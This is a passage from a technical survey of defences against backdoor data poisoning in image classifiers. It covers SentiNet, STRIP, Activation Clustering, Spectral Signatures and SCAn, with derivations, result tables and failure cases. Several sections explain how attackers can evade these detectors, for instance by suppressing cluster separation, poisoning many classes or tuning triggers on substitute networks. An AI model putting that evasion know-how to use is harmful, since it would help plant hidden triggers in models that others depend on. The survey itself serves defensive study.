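SentiNet's control test is the main reason it can't handle large triggers. A large trigger changes many predictions, but noise of the same size also lowers the network's confidence, so the test gives the same result as it would for a large harmless object. Chou and colleagues found that patches covering more than about 35% of the image could fall below the detection boundary and still succeed 90% of the time. They point out that a large enough picture of a real toaster will also make a network predict "toaster", and it is not obvious that this should count as an attack.

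The SentiNet paper also lists triggers made of separate pieces as an open problem. In its test with two patches, the masks covered both 97.4% of the time, but either patch could fool the network alone. A trigger whose parts work only in combination would be harder to detect.

STRIP has no such limit in principle, because it disturbs the whole image and never has to decide where the trigger is. Its difficulties with blended triggers in later tests come from how well the trigger survives the disturbance. It is also much faster. SentiNet took about 2.5 seconds per image, most of it for selective search, which Chou and colleagues consider acceptable for face recognition but not for driving. (The networks and image sizes were different, so the comparison with STRIP's 6 milliseconds is only a rough one.)

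In return, SentiNet locates the trigger. This is useful because an alarm alone isn't enough for a system to decide what to do next. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in world models, learned simulators that a controller uses to choose its actions. They found that a detector could flag the trigger during operation but couldn't restore the correct behaviour. With SentiNet's mask, a system can cover the suspicious region and classify the rest of the image.

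The two detectors also test dominance differently. SentiNet counts how often the suspect region produces the target class on clean images of many kinds, which is close to a direct estimate of the global misclassification rate. STRIP leaves the original subject in every copy, only fainter, so it measures whether the trigger and that subject together still produce the target class when another image is blended in. Only STRIP is suited to detecting a faint pattern that covers the whole frame and works on every image, because SentiNet tests a single region. A small sticker that works only on stop signs is hard for both to detect, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

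## Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures: splitting each class by its internal representations

Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures search the training set for poisoned images, before an attacker can use the trigger. They train a network on the suspect data, take one label at a time and look for two groups among the representations of the images with that label. Both methods need poisoned and clean images to be separable in these representations, and neither tests whether the trigger can override other images. The two papers give different reasons for expecting this latent separability.

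### Why poison should stand apart

Chen and colleagues expected a poisoned image to lie near its source class in representation space, and so away from genuine members of the target class. They reasoned that a poisoned stop sign looks almost exactly like a clean one, and that a network with a successful backdoor still has to tell clean stop signs from speed limit signs.

They checked this on handwritten digits by merging 7, 8 and 9 into a single class and poisoning it with 4s, 5s and 6s. In a plot of the activations, the poisoned samples lay close to the clean 4s, 5s and 6s. The 7s, 8s and 9s were much less separated from each other, probably because the network never had to learn to distinguish them.

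This argument doesn't depend on dominance, and a very dominant trigger would weaken it. If the trigger wiped out all evidence of the stop sign, there would be no reason to expect the poisoned images to lie near the stop signs. In the plot by Tang and colleagues, triggered images from two source classes overlapped but stayed apart from the target class, which suggests that real networks keep only some of the source information.

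Tran and colleagues argue that training encourages the network to amplify the trigger's signal, which is closer to the dominance assumption. But their guarantee requires only that the means of the clean and poisoned groups be far enough apart, whether because of the trigger or because of what remains of the stop sign.

Neither argument proves that the groups will separate. The output layer works correctly as long as both groups are on the right side of its boundary, and ordinary training doesn't reward the network for keeping them apart. Chen and colleagues thought this would be hard to exploit, because an attacker who only supplies data would need poison that resembles the target class under whatever architecture and training settings the defender chooses. They saw no obvious way around the defence but called for more work. Later attacks found ways to suppress the separation.

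### Activation Clustering step by step

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training image through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Group the activations by label.
4. Reduce each group to 10 dimensions with independent component analysis (ICA), which rewrites the activations as mixtures of a few statistically independent signals.
5. Split each group in two with 2-means. This algorithm places two centres, assigns each point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its points and repeats until nothing changes.
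6. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

The reduction in step 4 matters because near and far points are hard to tell apart in very high dimensions. Six or fourteen components worked about as well as ten, and ICA worked better than principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance. Chen and colleagues also found that using only the last hidden layer gave better detection on digits than including earlier layers.

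Step 6 is needed because 2-means returns two clusters even when the class contains no poison. Chen and colleagues propose three ways to judge the clusters.

To test whether a cluster is poisoned, the defender removes it, trains a new network on the remaining data and uses that network to classify the removed images. Let *l* be the number of removed images that receive their training label and *p* the number that receive the most common other label. The cluster counts as clean if *l*/*p* is above a threshold, which Chen and colleagues set at 1 by default. Suppose the cluster contains 150 images labelled "speed limit", and the new network classifies 140 of them as stop signs and 3 as speed limits. The ratio is about 0.02, so the cluster counts as poisoned, and the defender also learns that the source class is stop signs.

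The relative size test relies on poisoned samples forming a small cluster, while a clean class splits more evenly. The defender chooses the largest share of a class that an attacker could plausibly have poisoned and flags any cluster below that share.

The **silhouette score** measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each point, let *a* be its average distance to the other points in its cluster and *b* its average distance to the points in the other cluster. The point's score is (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*), and the class's score is the average over all its points. A score near 1 means the clusters are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means the split is arbitrary. If the score is high, the defender treats the smaller cluster as poison.

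Chen and colleagues also describe ways for a person to check the result. For images, they shrink all the images in a cluster and arrange them in a mosaic. A mosaic from the speed-limit class showed stop signs with Post-it notes. For text, they extract the main topics of each cluster.

### Near-perfect clusters, less reliable tests

Chen and colleagues tested their method on three datasets. On MNIST, they added a pattern of inverted pixels to digits from each class and labelled them as the next digit up. On LISA, a set of US traffic signs, they repeated the stop-sign attack. On a set of film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, they added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative.

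With 10% poison, clustering separated poisoned from clean MNIST images with 99.97% accuracy and an F1 score of 99.96%. (The F1 score combines the share of flagged items that are poisoned with the share of poisoned items that are flagged.) Results with 15% and 33% poison were nearly identical. Accuracy and F1 were both 100% on LISA with 15% and 33% poison, and on the reviews with 10%.

Clustering the raw MNIST pixels at 10% poison gave an F1 score of 15.8% and an accuracy of only 58.6%, which is worse than flagging nothing. So the separation comes from what the network has learned. At 33% poison, however, raw pixels gave an F1 score of 86.4%, which suggests that this trigger was fairly easy to find at a high poison rate.

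A varied class might split along its own natural divisions rather than into clean and poisoned samples. To test this, Chen and colleagues used the merged class of 7s, 8s and 9s as both source and target. They also poisoned LISA's warning signs, a class that ranges from pedestrian crossings to traffic lights, with both stop signs and speed limits. Accuracy was at least 99.9% in all five tests, and the lowest F1 score was 99.68%.

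Recognising which classes contained poison was harder. The next table gives the three tests' results for poisoned and clean versions of ten classes. The retraining columns show *l*/*p*.

| Class | Silhouette, poisoned | Silhouette, clean | Smaller cluster, poisoned | Smaller cluster, clean | Retraining, poisoned | Retraining, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 15% | 47% | 0.01 | 15.18 |
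| MNIST 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 15% | 42% | 0 | 8.92 |
| MNIST 2 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 15% | 43% | 0.01 | 8.35 |
| MNIST 3 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 15% | 44% | 0.01 | 6.49 |
| MNIST 4 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 15% | 30% | 0 | 15.47 |
| MNIST 5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 15% | 37% | 0 | 9.40 |
| MNIST 7, 8 and 9 merged | 0.15 | 0.11 | 15% | 30% | 0.01 | 23.74 |
| LISA speed limits | 0.13 | 0.11 | 15% | 37% | 0.13 | 3.54 |
| LISA warnings | 0.09 | 0.09 | 29% | 45% | 0 | 5.83 |
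| Negative reviews | 0.30 | 0.07 | 9% | 44% | 0.01 | 315.5 |

Chen and colleagues suggest a silhouette threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. At 0.12, the test would miss two of the ten poisoned classes, MNIST 2 and the LISA warnings, and flag no clean ones. A threshold below 0.10 would catch MNIST 2 but also flag three clean classes that score 0.11, and catching the warnings would require a threshold of 0.09 or less. Chen and colleagues write that a poisoned class always scored higher than its clean version, but the warning signs score 0.09 in both. Comparing scores with a trusted clean set would therefore not have exposed that class, even though 2-means had separated its poison perfectly. The silhouette score measures how compact the clusters are, and the warning class isn't compact because it contains many kinds of sign.

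*PCAP-Backdoor (2025)* shows that the threshold may not carry over to other data. In a backdoored classifier of network traffic, two clusters scored 0.62 and three scored 0.73, so the test favoured three clusters, while the method expects two. The paper counts this as a failure of Activation Clustering. But 0.62 is far above 0.15, so a defender using the threshold from the digits would have raised an alarm.

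The size test has less margin than it first appears. The poisoned warning class split 29/71, and two clean MNIST classes split 30/70. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) flagged the smaller cluster if it contained at most 35% of its class. On clean CIFAR-10 data, three of five training runs raised no false alarms, but the other two flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images, which Tamang couldn't explain. Each class has 5,000 images, so those counts are 34.6% and 30.0% of one class, as would happen if a single clean class in each run had split just unevenly enough to fall below the limit.

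Retraining gives by far the clearest results. The highest ratio for a poisoned cluster is 0.13 and the lowest for a clean one is 3.54, so the default threshold of 1 classifies every cluster correctly here. Chen and colleagues recommend this test, but it requires training a new network for each cluster the defender wants to check.

It also has two weaknesses that these experiments couldn't reveal. If 2-means leaves enough poison outside the removed cluster, the new network learns the backdoor again and classifies the removed poison as the attacker intended, which makes the cluster look clean. Clean-label poison could also look clean because its true class is the target class, so even a network without the backdoor would tend to give it its training label.

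After finding poison, a defender can delete it and retrain, or give it the label of its source class and continue training. On MNIST with 33% poison, continued training took 14 passes through the relabelled data, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full set. Across the ten digit classes, the error rate on clean and poisoned images together fell from 31–35% to at most 1.6%.

### How Spectral Signatures ranks the images in a class

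Spectral Signatures ranks the images in every class by how suspicious they are and removes a fixed number from the top, without deciding whether the class contains poison. Tran and colleagues specify the following steps.

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. For each label, collect the representations R(xᵢ) and subtract their mean, R̂.
3. Stack the centred vectors as the rows of a matrix and compute its top right singular vector, v. This is the direction of length 1 along which the class varies most.
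4. Give each image the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)², its squared distance from the mean along v.
5. Remove the 1.5ε images with the highest scores, where ε is an upper bound on the number of poisoned images.
6. Train a new network from scratch on what remains.

Tran and colleagues used the representations from the second-to-last block of a residual network because that layer gave the best results on average. Applying the same steps to raw pixels didn't expose the poison. Simpler measures on the representations, such as the length of each vector or its projection onto a random direction, left a lot of overlap between clean and poisoned examples. Other researchers have since applied the method to models of source code, as in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection (2025)*.

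The method depends on poison changing the direction of greatest variance, and a short calculation shows when that happens. Let ε now be the poison's share of one class. The clean representations have mean μ_D and covariance Σ_D, the poisoned ones have mean μ_W and covariance Σ_W, and Δ = μ_D − μ_W is the gap between the means. The mean of the whole class is

μ_F = (1 − ε)μ_D + εμ_W

so the clean mean is εΔ away from it and the poisoned mean is −(1 − ε)Δ away. Each group's spread around μ_F is its spread around its own mean plus a term for that offset. The offset adds ε²ΔΔᵀ for the clean images and (1 − ε)²ΔΔᵀ for the poisoned ones. Weighting these terms by the size of each group gives

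(1 − ε)ε²ΔΔᵀ + ε(1 − ε)²ΔΔᵀ = ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

and the covariance of the whole class is therefore

Σ_F = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The last term has rank one, so it adds variance only along the line joining the two means, and the amount it adds is ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². If this is large compared with the variance within each group, v will lie close to that line, and the poison will be far from the class mean along it.

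The toy example with the three kinds of sign used the condition that ‖Δ‖² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² bounds each group's variance. If this condition holds and ε is below one half, the lemma by Tran and colleagues guarantees a cut-off along v with less than a fraction ε of the clean images above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned images below it. The table below gives the required distances. Its last two columns assume that v lies exactly along the line between the means.

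| Poison's share of the class | Required distance between means | Variance added along the line | Clean mean to class mean | Poisoned mean to class mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7σ | 5.4σ² | 0.77σ | 7.0σ |
| 5% | 11.0σ | 5.7σ² | 0.55σ | 10.4σ |
| 1% | 24.5σ | 5.9σ² | 0.24σ | 24.2σ |

The added variance is a little under 6σ² in every row. A small number of poisoned images must lie much further away than a large number to add this much variance, so an attacker who poisons fewer images makes the condition harder to meet.

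The guarantee allows almost a share ε of clean images above the cut-off in addition to the poison, so a defender would have to remove nearly 2ε, not 1.5ε, to be sure of removing everything above it. The proof also drops terms that are negligible only when ε is small. But it uses Chebyshev's inequality, which must hold for every possible distribution and is very pessimistic for most real ones. The condition is sufficient for detection but not necessary, as the paper's own measurements show.

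### Singular values and removals on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues report the three largest singular values of the centred representations for two attacks, one that labels planes as birds and one that labels cars as cats.

| Images under the label | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds and poisoned planes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |
| Cats | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
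| Cats and poisoned cars | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |

A rank-one term should have this effect. The poison adds one new direction with the largest value, and the old values each move down one place almost unchanged. The largest value for clean birds, 1,194, is close to the second largest after poisoning, 1,207.

These figures also give the distance between the means. Both backdoors needed 500 poisoned images alongside 5,000 clean ones to work properly, so ε is about 9.1%. The poison moved the mean of the bird class by 6.2, which should equal ε‖Δ‖, so the two means were about 68 apart. The variance of the clean birds in their most variable direction is 1,194²/5,000, or 285, so σ is at least 16.9. The lemma therefore requires a distance of at least 137, about twice the estimated distance. For the cats, the distance was about 81 and the requirement at least 117.

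Removal still worked when Tran and colleagues tested it on 18 backdoors with different class pairs, shapes, colours and positions, each once with 500 poisoned images and once with 250. With 500, one round of removal never left more than seven poisoned images per attack, and it left 19 out of 9,000 across all 18 attacks. With 250, it left 116 out of 4,500. Of these, 57 came from the least successful attack, which had a success rate of 74.2%, and most of the rest came from other attacks with success rates below 90%. In these tests, then, the method missed more poisoned images when the network had learned the backdoor less well.

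After retraining, the network gave triggered images the target label at a rate within 1.5 percentage points of that of a network trained on clean data. For one pair of classes the rate was still 8.3%, but the clean network confused those classes 8.0% of the time.

Tran and colleagues also tested a more varied class, similar to the merged digits, by combining cats and dogs into "pets". This should increase the variance among clean images and make poison harder to find. Their method still removed every poisoned car labeled "pets" in all eight runs, and it left at most six poisoned pets labeled "automobile".

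The algorithm also discards clean data. With a bound of 500, it removes 750 images from each of ten classes, or 7,500 in total. At most 500 of these are poison, so at least 7,000 are clean, which is 14% of the clean data. With a bound of 250, the loss is at least 3,500 clean images, or 7%. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 92% to 93% in both cases, presumably because CIFAR-10 still had enough images left. *CatBack (2025)*, which tests backdoors in tabular data, reports that removing samples from every untargeted class did reduce performance on clean data.

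A cautious defender can discard far more clean data. IBM's open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox implements both methods in its *art.defences.detector.poison* module. The module's default settings for Spectral Signatures, 33% expected poison and a multiplier of 1.5, imply trimming about half of every class. Its "smaller" option for Activation Clustering treats the cluster with fewer points as poison. In the clean classes that Chen and colleagues tested, that cluster contained 40% of the data on average.

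### Too little poison, and too much

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) tests both methods on CIFAR-10 with a one-pixel trigger and progressively fewer poisoned images. The poisoned images are trucks labelled as deer, and each method can remove 1.5 times as many images as were poisoned.

| Poisoned images | Attack success with no defence | Poison removed by Spectral Signatures | Attack success afterwards | Poison removed by clustering | Attack success afterwards |
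|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 0.4% | 375 | 82.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 88.0% | 54 | 90.4% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 83.4% | 11 | 84.2% |

With 125 poisoned images, Spectral Signatures removed only clean images, and the retrained network was more vulnerable than before. The results with 250 are much worse than those of Tran and colleagues, who usually removed nearly all the poisoned images when there were that many. The choice of classes seems to explain some of the difference. Hayase and colleagues repeated the one-pixel attack on nine more class pairs, and with 500 poisoned images, Spectral Signatures removed between 195 and 491 of them. With 125, it removed ten or fewer for eight of the ten pairs, and 15 and 94 for the other two.

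The SPECTRE paper attributes these failures to the direction that Spectral Signatures checks, v, along which the class's representations vary most. Clean images vary much more in some directions than in others. If the poison differs from them along a direction in which they otherwise vary little, v may still reflect an ordinary difference, such as pose or background. The poison can then be undetectable along v even though another direction would separate it easily. The paper's proposed detector rescales the clean variation before looking for outliers.

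The bird measurements give an estimate of when this happens. With 500 poisoned planes, the variance along the new top direction was about 473, with roughly 384 from the gap between the means and the other 90 from ordinary spread. The most variable direction among clean birds has a variance of 285, so the poison clearly stands out. If the gap stayed the same, the variance along the poisoned direction would fall to about 300 with 250 poisoned images, barely above 285. With 125, it would be about 200, and v would point in a different direction. Another attack won't have exactly these numbers, but the estimate puts the breakdown in the same range of doses as the table.

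The comparison is less fair to Activation Clustering. Hayase and colleagues gave it an oracle that identified the cluster with more poison, but then removed random images from that cluster up to the fixed limit, whereas the original method removes the whole cluster. The 375 poisoned images out of 750 show that the chosen clusters were about half poison, and removing whole clusters might have caught more. They also replaced ICA with PCA. Common versions of ICA rescale the components to equal variance, which PCA doesn't do by default, so this version was probably more likely to split a class along its largest natural variation. Even so, these clusters were much less pure than the near-perfect ones on MNIST, where poison made up at least 10% of the class and the images were much simpler.

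More poison isn't always easier to detect either. Tamang poisoned 1%, 5% and 10% of the whole CIFAR-10 training set with a small white square. All the poison had the same label, so it made up 9%, 33% and 50% of the target class. Activation Clustering found 91.6%, 96.0% and 0% of it, respectively. The last result follows from the size limit, because a cluster with half the class isn't a minority.

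The AUROC of Spectral Signatures fell from 0.934 to 0.811 and then to 0.545. Most of the first drop comes from the way Tamang measured it. The test replaced each score with its rank inside its class, so every clean class also contributed images with top ranks, and even a perfect ordering of the target class would have reached only about 0.96, 0.85 and 0.78. The collapse at the highest dose is real, and Tamang lists it as unexplained. One explanation follows from the formulas above. The clean mean is ε‖Δ‖ from the class mean and the poisoned mean is (1 − ε)‖Δ‖ from it, so the distances are equal at ε = 1/2. The two groups then differ only in which side of the class mean they lie on. Squaring the distance removes that difference, so the groups may have the same scores even if they are perfectly separable along v.

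An attacker may struggle to supply half of a class in a large dataset. It would be easier in a rare class, where a few hundred images may be enough, and easier still if several contributors worked together.

### What the defender has to get right

Activation Clustering can be used to identify a class as clean, and it needs no estimate of the amount of poison unless the defender uses the size test. Spectral Signatures needs a bound on that amount, but it doesn't depend on a yes-or-no test that can fail even after the poison has separated, as the silhouette score did for the warning signs. Its geometric assumption is stricter in one respect, because the poison has to stand out along the single direction of greatest variance, while 2-means can use any of ten components.

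Neither method requires a clean set, but one would help with the choices that both leave to the defender. Chen and colleagues would use one to find the normal silhouette score for each class. For Spectral Signatures, a defender could use one to check how much a cautious bound reduces accuracy.

*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) tests how the methods perform when a defender can't tune them to a known attack. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues planted seven different backdoors in CIFAR-10 at once and used Spectral Signatures to remove 15% of each class. It was the best of the existing defences they tried on that dataset, but three of the seven attacks still succeeded almost every time. With the same settings, it failed on GTSRB. Each backdoor had its own target label, so no class contained two kinds of poison, and the results probably depend more on the kinds of trigger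 than on the number of attacks.

*SCRUB-FL (2026)*, a defence for models that many participants train jointly, runs both Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures and treats a sample as suspicious if either flags it. Combining them can help when clustering fails because of a size limit, or when Spectral Signatures checks the wrong direction. It can't help much if the poison doesn't form a distinct group, as with one of the attacks on speech models in *Where Do Backdoors Live? (2025)*.

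## SCAn: comparing how representations are distributed across classes

Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures analyse each class on its own, so they work less well on a class that varies a lot for reasons unrelated to poisoning. The LISA warning signs, for example, had the same silhouette score with and without poison. SCAn (statistical contamination analyser) uses many classes to estimate normal variation and compares each class with that estimate.

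Tang and colleagues base this design on what an attacker can change. Someone who adds stop signs to the speed-limit class can try to make them blend in with the genuine speed-limit signs, but has little influence on how images vary within the other classes, which consist mostly of other people's data. If the speed-limit class spreads out in a way that no other class does, it probably contains two kinds of image.

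The comparison makes sense only if the variation within a class has the same distribution in every clean class. Tang and colleagues assume this because photographs of traffic signs differ in light, angle and distance whatever the sign shows, and people smile or turn their heads whoever they are. The assumption holds in the toy example, where each of the three kinds of sign fills a disc of radius 1.

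### Identity plus variation

SCAn treats the representation *r* of an image from class *t* as a sum of two independent parts:

r = μₜ + ε

The identity vector μₜ is the same for every image in the class, and the variation ε differs from image to image. (In the discussion of Spectral Signatures, ε stood for the share or number of poisoned images.) Both follow normal distributions with mean zero, with covariance matrices S_μ and S_ε. S_μ describes how the class identities differ from each other, and S_ε describes how the images of one class spread around their identity. The model comes from face recognition. *When Face Recognition Meets with Deep Learning* (2015) describes Joint Bayesian, a widely used method that applies the model to decide whether two photographs show the same person.

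In a contaminated class, the genuine images have identity μ₁ and the poisoned images have identity μ₂, but both carry the same label. SCAn assumes that the two groups share the covariance S_ε.

SCAn estimates the two covariances from the clean set with an expectation-maximisation (EM) procedure, which repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the identity of each class from its clean images, using the current covariances.
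2. Subtract the identity from each image's representation to get the variation.
3. Recalculate S_μ from the identities and S_ε from the variations.

For a class with *m* clean images and a mean representation r̄, the formula in step 1 simplifies to m S_μ(m S_μ + S_ε)⁻¹ r̄. In one dimension, with S_μ = 4, S_ε = 1 and five images, this is 20/21 of the mean. The estimate approaches the mean as the number of images grows, so the identity of a large class is nearly its average representation.

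### Splitting each class in two

SCAn then takes the full training set and splits every class into two groups, whether or not the class contains poison.

1. Assign each image to one of two groups at random.
2. Estimate the identities μ₁ and μ₂ of the groups.
3. Compute the direction v = S_ε⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂) and the cut-off t = ½(μ₁ᵀS_ε⁻¹μ₁ − μ₂ᵀS_ε⁻¹μ₂).
4. Put an image in group 1 if vᵀr > t and in group 2 otherwise.
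5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the groups stop changing.

(Tang and colleagues print the inequality in step 4 the other way round, which only swaps the names of the groups.)

This is 2-means in a rescaled space. Let z = S_ε^(−1/2) r be the rescaled representation, and let m₁ and m₂ be the rescaled identities. The condition vᵀr > t then rearranges to

‖z − m₁‖² < ‖z − m₂‖²

so each image joins the group with the nearer centre. The only difference from 2-means is the slight shrinkage of the identities. In the rescaled space, ordinary variation within a class has a variance of 1 in every direction.

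To measure how much the split improves the fit, SCAn compares two hypotheses: that all representations in the class come from one normal distribution, and that they come from two with different means and the same covariance S_ε. The statistic J is twice the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In the rescaled space it equals the total squared distance of the images from a single centre, minus their total squared distance from the centres of their own groups. With n₁ and n₂ images in the groups and N in total, this comes to

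J = (n₁n₂/N) ‖m₁ − m₂‖²

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) derives the same formula for a split that correctly separates clean images from poison. J is then N times the variance that poison adds to a class in the analysis of Spectral Signatures, except that distance is measured in the rescaled space. For a given distance, J is largest when poison makes up half of the class, the proportion at which both Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures collapsed in Tamang's test.

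The rescaling addresses the problem Hayase and colleagues found in Spectral Signatures, where ordinary variation hides the poison. Suppose a class has 100 images, ten of them poisoned. Lighting varies with a standard deviation of 5, and the poison lies 4 units away in a direction where the standard deviation is 1. Without rescaling, splitting the images into bright and dark reduces the total squared distance by about 1,590, while splitting them into clean and poisoned reduces it by only 144. Ordinary 2-means would therefore sort the images by brightness. After rescaling, the brightness split reduces the total by about 64, and the poison split still reduces it by 144.

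### Why J has no fixed threshold

Any clean class of 100 normally distributed images gives J ≈ 64. Along a direction with variance 1, splitting the class at its mean gives two halves whose means each lie √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 from the class mean. The two means are therefore 1.60 apart, so J = (50 × 50/100) × 1.60² ≈ 64.

| Class of 100 images | Group sizes | Distance between means | J |
|---|---|---|---|
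| Clean, halved at the mean | 50 and 50 | 1.60 | 64 |
| Ten poisoned images, 3 units away | 90 and 10 | 3 | 81 |
| Ten poisoned images, 6 units away | 90 and 10 | 6 | 324 |

The values for the poisoned classes assume that the split separates clean from poisoned images exactly. The best split gives a J at least as high, so 81 and 324 are approximate minimums. With the poison 3 units away, the best split gives a J of about 109, but it puts about 30 images in the smaller group, and 20 of them are clean. SCAn can thus detect that a class is contaminated without accurately separating its clean and poisoned images. At 6 units, the best split separates them almost exactly.

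In the one-dimensional example, J for a clean class would average 1 if someone fixed the two groups before looking at the data. It reaches 64 because the algorithm chooses the groups that make J large. A standard chi-squared test of J ignores that choice and would wrongly flag every clean class. SigClust, a statistical test that *Consistency of Lloyd's Algorithm Under Perturbations* (2023) analyses, addresses this problem by testing whether a 2-means split is stronger than a single normal distribution would produce.

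SCAn compares each class with the other classes instead. It takes the median of J over all classes and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the classes' J values from that median. The score for a class is

J* = |J − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the values are normally distributed. SCAn reports a class as contaminated if J* is above exp(2), or about 7.39. (Tang and colleagues standardise J by its degrees of freedom first, but this cancels out if the number is the same for every class.)

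In the example, J would vary between clean classes by chance, with a standard deviation of about 10. A contaminated class would therefore need a J of about 64 + 7.39 × 10, or 138, to be flagged. SCAn would flag the class with poison at 6 units but miss the one with poison at 3 units, even with the best split. With ten times as many images of each kind, clean classes would score about 640 with a standard deviation of 30, which would put the threshold at about 860. The class with poison at 3 units would then score about 1,090, so SCAn would flag it.

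J is a sum over images, so it grows with class size, and a clean class of 1,000 images would look badly contaminated among clean classes of 100. Dividing J by the number of images would remove most of this effect, but the published formula doesn't include this step.

The comparison also needs more than a few classes. With only two, the median lies halfway between their J values and the MAD is half the difference, so J* is always 1/1.4826, or 0.67, for both. Tang and colleagues ran one two-class test, adding 70 clean-label poison images to the dog class in a dataset of dogs and fish. They reported a far higher J for the dogs than for the fish, but SCAn's alarm rule could not have flagged either class.

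### How much clean data SCAn needs

In their main experiments, Tang and colleagues used traffic signs, ImageNet photographs and faces, each with four triggers. Poisoned images made up 2% of the training data, and another 1% were cover samples, which carry the trigger but keep their correct label. With a clean set equal to 10% of the data, J* was orders of magnitude higher for the target class than for the clean classes.

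They then reduced the clean set and found that 0.3% of the data was still enough. On GTSRB, that would be 118 images, or fewer than three per class. Their GTSRB network represents each image with 512 numbers, so S_ε has 131,328 distinct entries. A covariance matrix estimated from 118 images has no inverse without an extra step such as regularisation. A crude estimate may be good enough when there is a lot of poison to find, as with 2% of GTSRB, which is 784 images under a single label. Detecting a smaller attack would probably require a better estimate.

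SCAn was also unusually robust to poison in the clean set itself, tolerating up to 17% poisoned images in each class. According to *SAGE* (2026), *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) found that five representative defences collapsed when an attacker poisoned less than 1% of their trusted data.

SCAn can tolerate only a limited amount of poison in the clean set, because the poison inflates S_ε in its own direction and the rescaling then shrinks the gap that SCAn tests for. Suppose a share *q* of every class in the clean set is poison at a distance *d*, in a direction where clean images have variance 1. The estimated variance in that direction becomes 1 + q(1 − q)d², so the rescaled squared distance can never exceed 1/(q(1 − q)). At 17%, this limit is 7.1. A class of 100 images, ten of them poisoned, could then never score above 64, the value for a clean class, however far away the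 poison was. SCAn's success at 17% suggests that contamination in the experiment did less damage than in this worst case.

### Attacks on many classes at once

An attacker could try to raise J for many classes so that no single class stands out. Tang and colleagues tested this with triggers of the same shape in different colours, each with its own target class. With a clean set of 1% of the data, SCAn began to miss contaminated classes at eight triggers. On GTSRB, a larger clean set of 18% of the data was enough to handle attacks on 21 of the 43 classes.

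Detection gets harder as more classes are contaminated because the alarm limit depends on the median score. If 21 of 43 classes are contaminated and score higher than all the others, the median is the highest clean score, and the MAD grows to the full range of the clean scores. In the worked example, the alarm limit would rise from about 138 to about 500, and the class with poison at 6 units would go undetected. If more than half of the classes are contaminated, the median is the score of a contaminated class, and the comparison fails.

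Tang and colleagues argue that an attack on more than half the classes would be noticed. In their ImageNet experiment, such an attack reduced the network's accuracy from 76.3% to 71.1%, and the attack success rate fell from 99.3% to 58.4%. Later attacks have weakened this argument. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) found that poisoning some ImageNet classes can make the backdoor work on others. When 100 classes had only one poisoned image each, the success rate on those classes rose from almost nothing to over 70% as the attacker poisoned more images in other classes. In *IU*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) used faint triggers to target every class in ImageNet-1K. They reached success rates of up to 91.3% and poisoned as little as 0.16% of the data, with no loss of accuracy on clean images.

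That is about two poisoned images per class. Since each class has around 1,300 images, two more would hardly change J, wherever their representations lay. Such an attack would defeat SCAn's calculation even if the median were a reliable reference, because SCAn needs more than a few poisoned images in a class.

### Online use comes too late for the first attacks

For online detection, SCAn starts from a clean set, which contained 1,000 images in Tang and colleagues' tests. Each time a new image arrives, SCAn splits the image's class again and recalculates J*. It flags the image if J* is above the threshold and the image is in the group with fewer of the clean images. False positive rates stayed below 2% in these tests, but Tang and colleagues estimate that SCAn must process about 50 attack images before it can reliably detect later ones.

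The car that reads 100,000 signs would see only ten stickers, so SCAn would probably never accumulate enough evidence. A company that pools images from many cars would do better, but the first few dozen attacks would still succeed. Ma and colleagues consider this a severe security drawback, since an intruder could pass an authentication system dozens of times before anyone noticed. They also found that SCAn took 13.58 seconds per image on GTSRB, compared with 0.04 for STRIP and 0.11 for SentiNet, because it updates the split for every input. They used their own translation of the original code, so a more efficient version may be possible, but the gap is very large.

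The need for attack images also limits offline use. Someone who downloads a backdoored model and has only clean images will find nothing unusual in any class, because the second group isn't in the data.

### Attempts to evade SCAn

An attacker who knew S_ε could design poison that SCAn wouldn't separate from the target class. To see whether an attacker could estimate this matrix, Tang and colleagues trained 100 networks on GTSRB, changing only the random starting weights. The difference between two networks' matrices was typically about as large as the matrices themselves, so the researchers concluded that an attacker couldn't predict S_ε from substitute models.

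This seems too optimistic. J depends on distances after rescaling, and these don't change if a network's hidden units are reordered. The original and reordered networks would have very different S_ε matrices but the same value of J. An attacker doesn't need to know the matrix if poison that blends in on a substitute network also blends in on the real one, and this experiment didn't test whether it does.

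They also tried to evade SCAn by trial and error. Starting from a random trigger, they repeatedly poisoned GTSRB, trained a network, ran SCAn, estimated how changes to the trigger would affect J*, and adjusted the trigger to lower it. After 10,000 rounds, which took a month on two GPUs, J* had not fallen meaningfully. The trigger had hardly changed in size either, so the search may have failed to find a useful direction. Training a network from a new random start changes J* even if the trigger stays the same, and that noise could easily hide the effect of a small adjustment. The result rules out one slow method of attack, but an attacker could avoid this search by training poison directly on a substitute network.

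### Whether real networks fit the model

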